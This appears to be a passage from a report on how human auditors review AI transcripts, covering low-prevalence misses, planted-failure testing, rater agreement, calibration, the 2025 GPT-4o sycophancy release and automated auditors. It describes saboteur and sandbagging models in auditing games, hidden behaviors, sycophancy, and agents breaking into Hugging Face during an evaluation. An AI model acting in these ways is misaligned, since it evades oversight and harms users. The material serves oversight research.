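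Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work have the same problem. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with fictitious names and histories, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. The service had fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience. The mammograms were added slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of cases, up from 0.3%, and no radiologist reported recognizing an added case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session of about three hours.

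| | In the clinic (about 1% cancer) | In the laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so signs of all 15 were visible.

The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so the two settings differed in more than the base rate. Evans and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain the result, because people should try harder when they think the patients are real. A cleaner experiment would be almost impossible. Radiologists would notice immediately if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer, and nobody could read the thousands of healthy mammograms needed to reproduce a 1% base rate in a laboratory.

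### Threshold and skill

The radiologists may have missed more cancers in the clinic because they were worse at recognizing them there or because they wanted stronger evidence before they flagged one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each case gives the judge an impression of how suspicious it is, that unsafe cases give stronger impressions on average but overlap with harmless ones, and that the judge flags everything above a threshold. Two numbers then describe the judge:

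$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

$H$ is the judge's sensitivity and $F$ the false-positive rate. The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Skill is $d'$, the distance between the average impressions from unsafe and harmless cases. The threshold is $c$, which rises as the judge grows more reluctant to flag. (Researchers in this field often call $d'$ "sensitivity," but it is not the share of unsafe cases flagged.)

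The auditor in the earlier example has a $d'$ of 2.12. With exactly that skill, the auditor could work at any of these thresholds:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Alarms that are right if 40% are flawed | Alarms that are right if 1% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 75% | 4% |
| 70% | 5.5% | 89% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 95% | 23% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 98% | 43% |

At a base rate of 1%, none of these thresholds both catches most flawed models and produces alarms that are usually right. Only greater skill or more evidence could do both.

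A strict threshold can be sensible. If 10 of 1,000 models are flawed, the auditor in the top row makes 199 errors and the one in the bottom row makes 11. Evans and colleagues think that caution about rare events is usually sensible, and give the example of someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer. This caution makes less sense when misses are very harmful. If missing a saboteur is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an auditor should flag any model with more than about a 1% chance of being a saboteur.

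For the mammogram study, the formulas give a $c$ of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were stricter in the clinic. Their $d'$ was also lower there, at 1.37 compared with 1.79, but with only 50 cancers the difference could easily be chance.

A much larger body of evidence also indicates that the threshold changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets were rare (1% to 30% of cases) with searches where about half the cases had one. People's thresholds were stricter by 1.80 standard deviations when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their skill differed by only 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. Expertise did not reliably reduce this shift. The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because small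 studies reported the most extreme results, a sign that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished.

These were visual searches, most of them much quicker than reading a transcript. People show related effects when they match faces or watch for road hazards, so transcript readers probably do too. Searchers also have another threshold, for when to stop looking. An auditor with a long transcript could stop before reaching the passage that matters, and would then miss the sabotage however skilled they were at recognizing it.

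### How feedback moves the threshold

Immediate feedback helped the Czech readers of AI-written text, but an AI had written half the passages they saw. When targets are rare, people become stricter about calling something a target, and Caruso and colleagues found that this shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people seem to learn from it to expect nothing.

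Withholding feedback has a different risk. In some sorting tasks, as members of a category become rare, people who get no feedback start to include cases they would once have left out. An auditor who hardly ever sees real deception might similarly start to call ordinary vagueness deceptive. This effect hasn't appeared reliably in search tasks, but it suggests that two auditors with the same training could drift in opposite directions, depending on whether anyone corrects them.

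Trainers can control the mix of cases while still giving auditors the feedback they need to learn cues. *Chest X-ray evaluation training* describes an experiment in which 103 medical students practiced on sets with either 30% or 70% normal X-rays, then took a test with 60% normal X-rays. The researchers hypothesized that changing the mix would trade sensitivity against false alarms, as changing the threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal would.

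The mix of normal and abnormal cases also affects people's test scores. *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes* (Hardy, Flintham and Snaith, 2016) compared radiographers' results on a test set with many abnormal images and a set that matched their clinical workload. Their sensitivity was 87.1% on the first and 78.5% on the second. If they had only been more willing to call images abnormal in the first set, they should also have raised more false alarms there. False alarms were about equal, so the abnormal images in that set may also have been easier to spot. Either way, an auditor's score in a game with many flawed models probably overstates the share of flawed models they would catch at work.

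Telling auditors the true base rate may not be enough to fix this. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations people build from experience affect their searches differently from expectations they get from instructions. A course could teach cues using a set of cases with many failures, then finish with a long run of mostly harmless cases so that trainees experience the drop in the failure rate.

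### False threats in real baggage

Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports add fictional ones to their work. In threat image projection, a computer inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that the threat was fictional. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and lets managers measure performance.

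Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report earlier research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also found the work more engaging. Other differences between the airports could explain the rise, and the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is now.

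In the first experiment by Becker's team, 102 students looked for a T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms.

Further experiments had two possible targets, T and O, and varied how often each appeared in the added displays:

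- A letter that never appeared in them got no benefit, even though students were also looking for it.
- When 80% of the added displays contained one letter and 20% the other, students' detection of the common one rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.
- Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often in the added displays. They also made fewer misses in which they never looked at the target at all.
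- Most of the benefit remained when the added displays came without feedback, so meeting the target more often seems to matter more than hearing the result.

The drawback is that people learn what the inserts look like. A screener who mostly meets fictional guns may get better at finding guns but not unfamiliar kinds of bomb. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied inserts might help people search for weapons in general, but they haven't tested this. Screeners might also learn to recognize inserts by flaws in how the computer blends them into the bag, in which case their scores would measure the wrong skill.

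Inserts can also reduce accuracy. In earlier experiments by Wolfe's group, interrupting a search for rare targets with a burst of common ones, accompanied by feedback, was the only one of seven manipulations that helped people find more of the rare targets. But it also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Inserts may also cause alarm fatigue. If almost every bomb a screener finds is fictional, they may respond slowly to a real one. Laboratory sessions are too short to show whether that happens.

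A second reader may work as well as added test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Becker's team objects that a second reader can be too expensive, and that studies disagree about whether it reduces the prevalence effect.

In one laboratory alternative, people picked the item that most resembled a target instead of deciding whether a target was present, and the effect disappeared. But this method produces a suspect every time, and when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the suspect was a target, the effect returned. Auditors could still pick the most suspicious transcript in every batch to read closely, but they would have to guard against being too strict about what counts as a failure.

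### Planted failures in transcript review

A version for AI work would hide transcripts with known failures in an auditor's normal queue. It might work like this:

1. A colleague takes a real transcript and changes one part of it, for instance by adding a backdoor to a piece of code the model wrote.
2. The colleague puts it in the queue among genuine transcripts.
3. The auditor gives a verdict and a credence, as for any other transcript.
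4. The auditor immediately learns that the failure was planted, whether they caught it or not, and sees where it was.
5. The team records the result and keeps the transcript out of its incident statistics.

Altering a real transcript has an advantage over using one from a model trained to misbehave, which may write in a recognizable style. The planted failures would also have to vary widely and change with each new model, because the letter experiments suggest that auditors would improve only at finding failures like those they had already seen.

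Planting flaws in an AI agent's work can show how people miss them as well as how often. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent whose program contained a hidden defect. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total charges but ignored them. Participants' checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 of 71 tasks. In 23, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to review its code, which wouldn't necessarily expose the defect. Every task had a defect, so rarity can't explain the poor checking.

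No AI company or institute seems to report using planted failures to test its human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found that nobody had run such a test or shared one publicly. Apollo has planted failures in real records of agents' work to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but those tests did not cover the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

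Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant flaws throughout their AI agents' work and report the share that gets past both monitors and people. They note that US regulators already require similar tests for airport screeners and clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows. Such a test would measure the whole system but reveal little about the reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, so few of the planted flaws would reach a person. To measure human judgment, a company would have to place some of the flaws directly in the reviewers' queue.

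Even a small program could give useful numbers. If a team that reads 50 transcripts a week also got five planted ones, it would judge 260 planted transcripts a year. A measured miss rate of 30% would then have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If five reviewers split the planted transcripts evenly, each would judge 52, and the margin for each reviewer would be about 12 points.

Planting five unsafe transcripts a week would also make at least 9% of the queue unsafe, and at that rate reviewers might start to flag the genuine transcripts more readily too. That would be good for training, but the measured miss rate would no longer show how people perform when failures are rare. Evans and colleagues added cases sparingly for this reason, and took nine months to place 100. Reviewers who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues expect people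 to catch a higher share of planted flaws than of real ones.

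## Agreement, confidence and the weight of a hunch

A company can measure how often its reviewers are wrong by planting failures for them to find. Without planted failures, it may judge them by how well they agree with each other and how sure they sound, and both can mislead. The evidence on agreement is mostly direct, because researchers have often had several people label the same AI outputs. The evidence on severity ratings comes from computer security, and most of the evidence on confidence comes from medicine and forecasting.

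### How well raters agree

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers attack early language models and rate their own success from 0 to 4. Three other people then rated each of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks, so the researchers could check whether everyone meant the same thing by a successful attack.

The share of cases on which people agree is a poor measure of this, because people who flag few cases will often agree by luck. Two raters who each flag 5% of transcripts at random will agree on about 90% of them. Researchers therefore use measures such as kappa, which corrects for chance:

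$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the earlier example, two auditors read the same ten transcripts, flagged three each and agreed on eight. Chance agreement is $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$, so kappa is $(0.80 - 0.58)/0.42$, or 0.52, even though each auditor caught only one of the two unsafe transcripts.

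Agreement on the 1,000 attacks, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings of their own work. Attackers knew what they had been trying to do, and may have seen successes that others didn't.

Newer studies covered other kinds of harm. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people label borderline prompts that a strong safety filter had misclassified. For *DisaBench* (2026), four people judged whether AI responses were harmful to disabled people. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) collected harm ratings for the outputs of four models.

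| What people judged | Agreement beyond chance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack succeeded (yes or no, attackers left out) | 0.55 | *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* |
| Whether a borderline prompt is harmful | 0.55 | *Paved with True Intents* |
| Whether a response is harmful to disabled people | 0.31 | *DisaBench* |
| How harmful the outputs of four models are | 0.80 | *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* |
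| The same, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet only | 0.53 | *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* |

These figures don't show which group of raters was best, partly because kappa depends on the base rate. Take two raters who each catch 90% of unsafe cases and flag 5% of harmless ones, and whose mistakes are independent. If half the cases are unsafe, their kappa is 0.72. If 5% are unsafe, it is 0.41, even though they are just as skilled and agree on more cases. A team should therefore expect a lower kappa when reading mostly harmless transcripts than in an auditing game.

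### Severity ratings that change

People can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard method in computer security for rating how severe a software flaw is. The rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 people who use the system at work rate descriptions of common flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, mixed with two new ones.

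| Flaw | Lower severity the second time | Same | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script stored on a web page | 5 | 19 | 8 |
| Server that reveals details of its software | 5 | 21 | 6 |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a browser cookie | 8 | 12 | 7 |

Of the 118 ratings, 51 moved to a different severity level, 24 down and 27 up. This looks like noise, since a general change of opinion would have moved most of them in one direction. Of the 59 people, 68% changed at least one rating. That is the share we would expect if everyone had been equally likely to change, so a few careless raters can't explain the result. Some of the changes may have been small, because a score of 6.9 counts as medium and 7.0 as high.

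Years of experience with the system made no difference to how correctly people applied it. People who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. The documentation indicates that an attack needs user interaction if the victim has to visit an infected page, but only 58% chose that answer for the stored script. One participant admitted picking a false answer to force a low score, so the calculated score only reflected a hunch.

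AI auditors rarely have even a formula like this, so their severity ratings may be less stable. They can check by re-rating 20 old cases after a few months without looking at their first answers. This takes little effort, requires no ground truth, and gives a minimum error rate. If an auditor reverses 40% of their yes-or-no verdicts, one verdict in each reversed pair must be wrong, so at least 20% of the verdicts across both rounds are wrong.

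### Shared errors and different values

When two people disagree on a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement also sets a minimum on the amount of error. People who agree can still share a mistake, so agreement doesn't limit how much error there could be.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared people's labels for 392 conversations with those of three AI models that had the same written rules. On intent, the human majority and the model majority disagreed in 91 cases. The researchers examined these cases and found that people made some mistakes systematically. For instance, they flagged death threats with no identifiable target because the threats sounded harmful, instead of applying the rule. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people gave equally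 dangerous prompts harm ratings as much as 100 points apart when the wording differed.

Adding more raters won't fix a mistake like that. If three people are each wrong 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three are wrong because they respond to the same alarming words, they make the same mistakes together, and the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

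High agreement can also come from easy cases. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 responses to attacks. The graders were unanimous on 928 of them (89%), mostly responses in which the attack had failed. Of the 48 responses that a human annotator had labeled as successful attacks, 39 were among the 112 on which the graders disagreed.

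Some of the disagreements were errors. One grader flagged 32 apparent refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, because it looked at the response without the request. Others came from different standards. When someone asked for fake news, a model wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two treated it as a parody rather than misinformation. The human labels are also open to question, because they came from one person. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can tell whether code would work may still accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

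Disagreement about harm can also reflect values. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that people construct harmfulness when they choose prompts, categories and measures, rather than discovering it as a fixed fact. The *DisaBench* raters ranked categories of harmful prompts in almost the same order but differed in how severe they considered the harms. Each rater gave the highest scores to the categories closest to their own experience of disability. When they judged responses, they agreed least about pity (kappa 0.09) and the erasure of disabled people (0.18). A rater who has often been pitied may be better at noticing pity or may hold responses to a stricter standard, and kappa can't distinguish the two.

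Leaving out disputed cases can change the measured harm rate. When a fifth rater settled the disputes in *DisaBench*, judging 57 cases harmful and 86 safe, the overall harm rate rose from 17.5% to 23.6%.

A team can find out what kind of disagreement it has by asking raters to rejudge disputed cases with the written standard in front of them. Disagreements that disappear were about what the standard meant. If raters agree on a response's likely effects but still disagree about whether those effects are acceptable, more training won't help, and the organization has to choose a standard.

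### Measuring confidence

To measure calibration, one groups a person's claims by stated credence and counts how many in each group were true. Here is an invented record of 60 claims by one auditor:

| Stated credence | Claims | True |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| 80% | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| 95% | 20 | 15 (75%) |

The auditor's average credence is 78%, but only 65% of the claims were true, so the auditor is overconfident by 13 percentage points. The bottom row, at 95% credence, is the most worrying, because a well-calibrated person would do as badly as the auditor did on those 20 claims only about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 9% of the time for the 20 claims at 80% credence.

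Good calibration is most useful on hard cases, because it tells people when to look further. Doctors seem to be bad at this. In an experiment published in 2013, 118 US general internists diagnosed four written cases. They correctly diagnosed 55% of the easier ones and 6% of the harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could stop them from finding their mistakes. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found something similar among doctors in training, who wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

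An auditor may have the same problem with a model that hides its flaws. The auditors in the UK institute's sandbagging game stated credences above 90% for three harmless models, although the game's scoring gave them a reason to exaggerate.

### Training people to be less sure

The best evidence that training can improve calibration comes from the Good Judgment Project. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. Some forecasters got about an hour of training, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where they fit, and beware of both overconfidence and excessive caution. The training halved their overconfidence over the following year. Forecasters overall were overconfident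 by only 3%, and trained forecasters who worked in teams were overconfident by 1%.

Trained forecasters also had better Brier scores than untrained ones, by 6% to 12% in each of four years. When forecasters recorded which lesson they had used, the most accurate forecasts were those that used the lesson about similar past events. An auditor can apply this lesson by starting from the base rate. If two of the last 40 models in an organization's records had a hidden aim, the auditor's credence that the next model has one should start near 5% and then change with the evidence.

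Other trials are less encouraging. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. At first, when analysts gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer, the ranges were too narrow, and the course helped them widen these. But on true-or-false questions they had been underconfident, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. The study had no control group, but Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general instead of teaching them when to doubt themselves.

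A randomized trial with doctors fits this explanation. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) gave 12 fairly hard cases to 69 doctors in training and showed half of them the correct diagnosis after each case. These doctors became no better calibrated than the others, and they were less sure of the diagnoses they got right. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another to judge which of two cities was larger. Neither learning the correct answers nor getting a score for their confidence improved people's calibration.

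Explanations may help more. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 125 medical interns to three groups, which each diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, another was told whether each diagnosis was right, and the third was also told how to recognize the correct diagnosis. On new X-rays, confidence was the best guide to accuracy among interns who had received explanations and the worst among those who had received no feedback. Feedback made no difference on difficult X-rays, but the test included only two of them.

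So it seems fairly easy to make people less sure of everything, but much harder to teach them which of their answers to doubt. An auditor whose confidence drops from 90% to 70% on every model may look better calibrated without being any better at telling one model from another. Trainers should check whether confidence has fallen more on wrong answers than on right ones. The Czech readers of AI-written text did learn which answers to doubt, but they judged one narrow kind of material and got feedback after every pair. Auditors may need separate practice for each kind of judgment they make.

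### A record of hunches

An auditor can gather this kind of feedback at work by treating each hunch as a small forecast:

1. When something in a transcript seems wrong, stop before investigating and write down a claim that can turn out true or false. "This model is deceptive" is too vague. "In 50 more runs of this task, the model will report a failed test as passed at least once" is specific enough.
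2. Write down a credence, starting from the base rate.
3. Copy the passage that caused the suspicion and name the cue in a few words.
4. Investigate, and have a colleague who hasn't seen the credence decide whether the claim was true.
5. Score the credence with the Brier rule, and record the result under the cue as well as under the auditor's name.
6. Do the same for some randomly chosen transcripts that seemed fine.

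Writing everything down first guards against hindsight. The random transcripts can reveal misses, and they show how often problems occur when nothing seems wrong.

After some months, part of the record might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Cue | Hunches | Average credence | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's summary leaves out a failed step | 20 | 50% | 9 (45%) |
| The model apologizes more than usual | 15 | 40% | 1 (7%) |

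With only 15 hunches, the true rate for the second cue could be from nearly 0 to 32% at 95% confidence. Even the top of that range is below the auditor's average credence of 40%, so the auditor has been giving apologies too much weight as a cue. If 7% of the random transcripts also had problems, the cue would probably be useless.

Nobody seems to have tested this routine on auditors, and the trials above suggest that scores alone may not be enough. Unlike the scores, the record of cues is meant to show auditors which ones to stop trusting. Auditors also have to restart the record, at least partly, when a new model changes what the cues mean.

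### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when experts have a hunch and nobody knows how much weight to give it. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update and why it went ahead with the release.

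The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the company ran automated evaluations of skills and behavior, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of people using the old version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

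Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks." Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and released it because of the good results from users.

OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On May 2 it wrote that the release had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had been hinting at something important. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches based on qualitative signals even when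 user tests look good.

Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and user tests over the vibe checks.

### What the case shows

The testers had noticed a real change that the evaluations missed. The user test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's training had rewarded the model for getting good ones. If people like flattery, it would have raised both the reward and the test result. Since the training and the test could share this error, their agreement was only weak evidence that the update was good, and the testers' unease was more independent.

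But the testers hadn't identified the problem. "Slightly off" would also describe a model that had become curt, wordy or dull. OpenAI wrote its account after it knew the problem was sycophancy, and in hindsight the testers' unease is easy to read as a warning about it.

The case also became public because the release went wrong. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Nobody else seems to have published such a figure for any AI company, and the weight of a hunch depends on it. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem that the usual tests miss, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of those updates:

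| Good updates that also make testers uneasy | Chance that an update has a problem, if testers are uneasy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 33% | 21% |
| 80% | 10% |

In the last row, the testers' unease carries no information at all.

The number of testers matters too. If each of 20 testers independently has a 5% chance of disliking a good update, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, but only an 8% chance that three or more will. A company should therefore collect impressions separately, before testers talk to each other, and report how many were uneasy and how many were asked. OpenAI reported only that "some" testers were uneasy.

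### Ignore it, block the release or test it

A company can ignore a vague hunch, let it block the release, or let it trigger a targeted test. The following numbers are assumptions chosen to show how these policies differ. Of 100 updates that pass the usual tests, ten have a serious problem. Testers feel uneasy about eight of those ten and about 30 of the 90 good updates. A targeted test finds 75% of the problems and wrongly flags 10% of the good updates.

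| Policy | Bad updates released | Good updates held back | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hunch | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Block the release | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Run a targeted test | 4 | 3 | 38 |

**Ignoring the hunch** is easier to defend than the GPT-4o case suggests. Simple formulas often do better than experts, as Goldberg found with psychologists. People also tend to dislike changes to something they know well, so testers may feel uneasy about any new version. A manager who can overrule good test results because of a feeling may also overrule them for other reasons. But a company that ignores hunches will catch only the problems it already measures. It does find out whether the hunch was right, but only by exposing its users to any problem.

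**Blocking the release** catches the most problems. With the numbers above, it is better than ignoring the hunch if one bad release does more harm than holding back about four good updates. It suits cases where the harm would be severe and hard to undo. Kahneman and Klein also saw the sense that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise. But if unease alone stops a launch, testers will face pressure to keep quiet, like the red teamers in China whose boss hinted that the defenders should win. Testers also can't learn from blocking alone whether they were right.

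A targeted test avoids most of both drawbacks and shows the testers whether they were right, but it is hard to know what to test. OpenAI's testers talked about tone and style, and a test of tone might have found no problem and given everyone false confidence. Testing also takes time, and a team that wants to launch may choose an easy test.

A company can reduce this problem by starting with the conversations that caused the unease. It could give testers 20 pairs of answers to the same questions, one from the old model and one from the new, without saying which is which. A tester who can't tell them apart may have felt uneasy because they knew the model had changed. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time. Testers who succeed could then mark the worse answer in each pair and say why. With GPT-4o, they might well have noticed that the new model kept agreeing with the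 user. The company could then have given both versions 100 bad plans and counted how many each praised.

A targeted test is probably the best default, as long as the release waits for the result. Blocking the release is better if nobody can design a useful test and the possible harm is grave. With the numbers above, blocking is also better if one bad release is worse than holding back about 14 good updates, ignoring the cost of the tests. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals goes further than one case can justify, but it allows a test first.

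A company could replace the assumed numbers with its own by recording every tester's impression of every candidate model, including models it never releases. A record of releases alone would grow too slowly to show how often its testers are right, because there are only about five major updates a year.

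## Judging alongside automated auditors

OpenAI's testers became uneasy about GPT-4o by talking to it themselves. Auditors now often start from the work of another AI, which has already questioned the new model, scored its behavior and picked out transcripts for them to read. There is direct evidence on what these systems miss, but the evidence on how such tools affect their users' skill comes from medicine, mostly from studies of doctors who search for growths in the bowel.

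### From seed instruction to verdict

In an audit like the one Samuel Bowman took part in at Anthropic, the work passes from people to machines and back:

1. People supply several hundred seed instructions, each describing a situation to try.
2. The automated auditor turns each instruction into a long exchange with the tested model.
3. An AI grader scores and summarizes every transcript.
4. The automated auditor combines the summaries into a report and averages the scores.
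5. A person chooses which transcripts to open.
6. That person interprets what looks odd, asks for more tests if necessary and gives a verdict.

A human reader can judge only the transcripts that the automated steps pass on. If those steps pass on 80% of the unsafe transcripts and the reader recognizes 90% of those, together they catch 72%, and a reader who recognized all of them would raise that only to 80%.

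Automated auditors' share of the work has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that an AI agent had found 7 of 10 behaviors planted in test models. An alignment assessment that Anthropic published in June 2026 includes Claude's review of that assessment. People still make the final decision, and they don't use a formula. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's judgments about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold "ultimately a function of vibes," but thinks most of them are good.

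### Why the averages hid two saboteurs

The automated report in the January 2026 game exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although the grader had usually flagged the damning transcripts correctly. A short calculation shows how averaging can lose them. Suppose a model produces 2,000 transcripts whose scores average 2 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. If ten of them contain blatant sabotage and score 10, they raise the average by

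$$\frac{10 \times (10-2)}{2{,}000} = 0.04$$

Chance alone typically moves the average by $2/\sqrt{2{,}000}$, or about 0.045, so nobody would notice.

Sorting the transcripts by score works much better. Even if 90 merely erratic transcripts also score 10, a person who reads 20 of the top 100 has a 90% chance of seeing at least one act of sabotage. Reading 20 of the 2,000 at random gives a 10% chance.

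Automated reports may not always need human correction. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the company's released ones. Reading the worst transcripts works only if the bad behavior is concentrated in a few of them. Subtle sandbagging might show only in a model's average performance, and the team had not seen its automated auditors investigate that effectively.

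### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Bowman had to recognize what the high-scoring transcripts meant. *AuditBench*, the library of models with hidden behaviors, shows how hard this step can be for an AI. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, one extra tool at a time. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model's hidden behavior, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

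The researchers also tested many of the tools separately by checking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Tools that passed often failed to help the investigator, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One of the tools was a set of summaries from Petri, an automated auditor of the kind Bowman used:

| Hidden behavior | Found without the summaries | Found with the summaries |
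|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviors | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The summaries helped the investigator find the behavior they covered but hindered it on another that it would have found without them. In runs where it read the summaries, the investigator questioned the model only about a third as often. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation, which it almost never considered otherwise.

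Sometimes the investigator had the evidence it needed but misread it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. In other cases, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator underused a good tool, often trying it only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.

An AI made these mistakes, and a stronger model might make fewer. Petri's standard instructions also concentrate on sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviors involved. But a person working from a well-written summary under a deadline could easily make the same mistakes.

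### An investigation too large to read

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers investigated the incident over six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. Even if the transcripts averaged only 750,000 words, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

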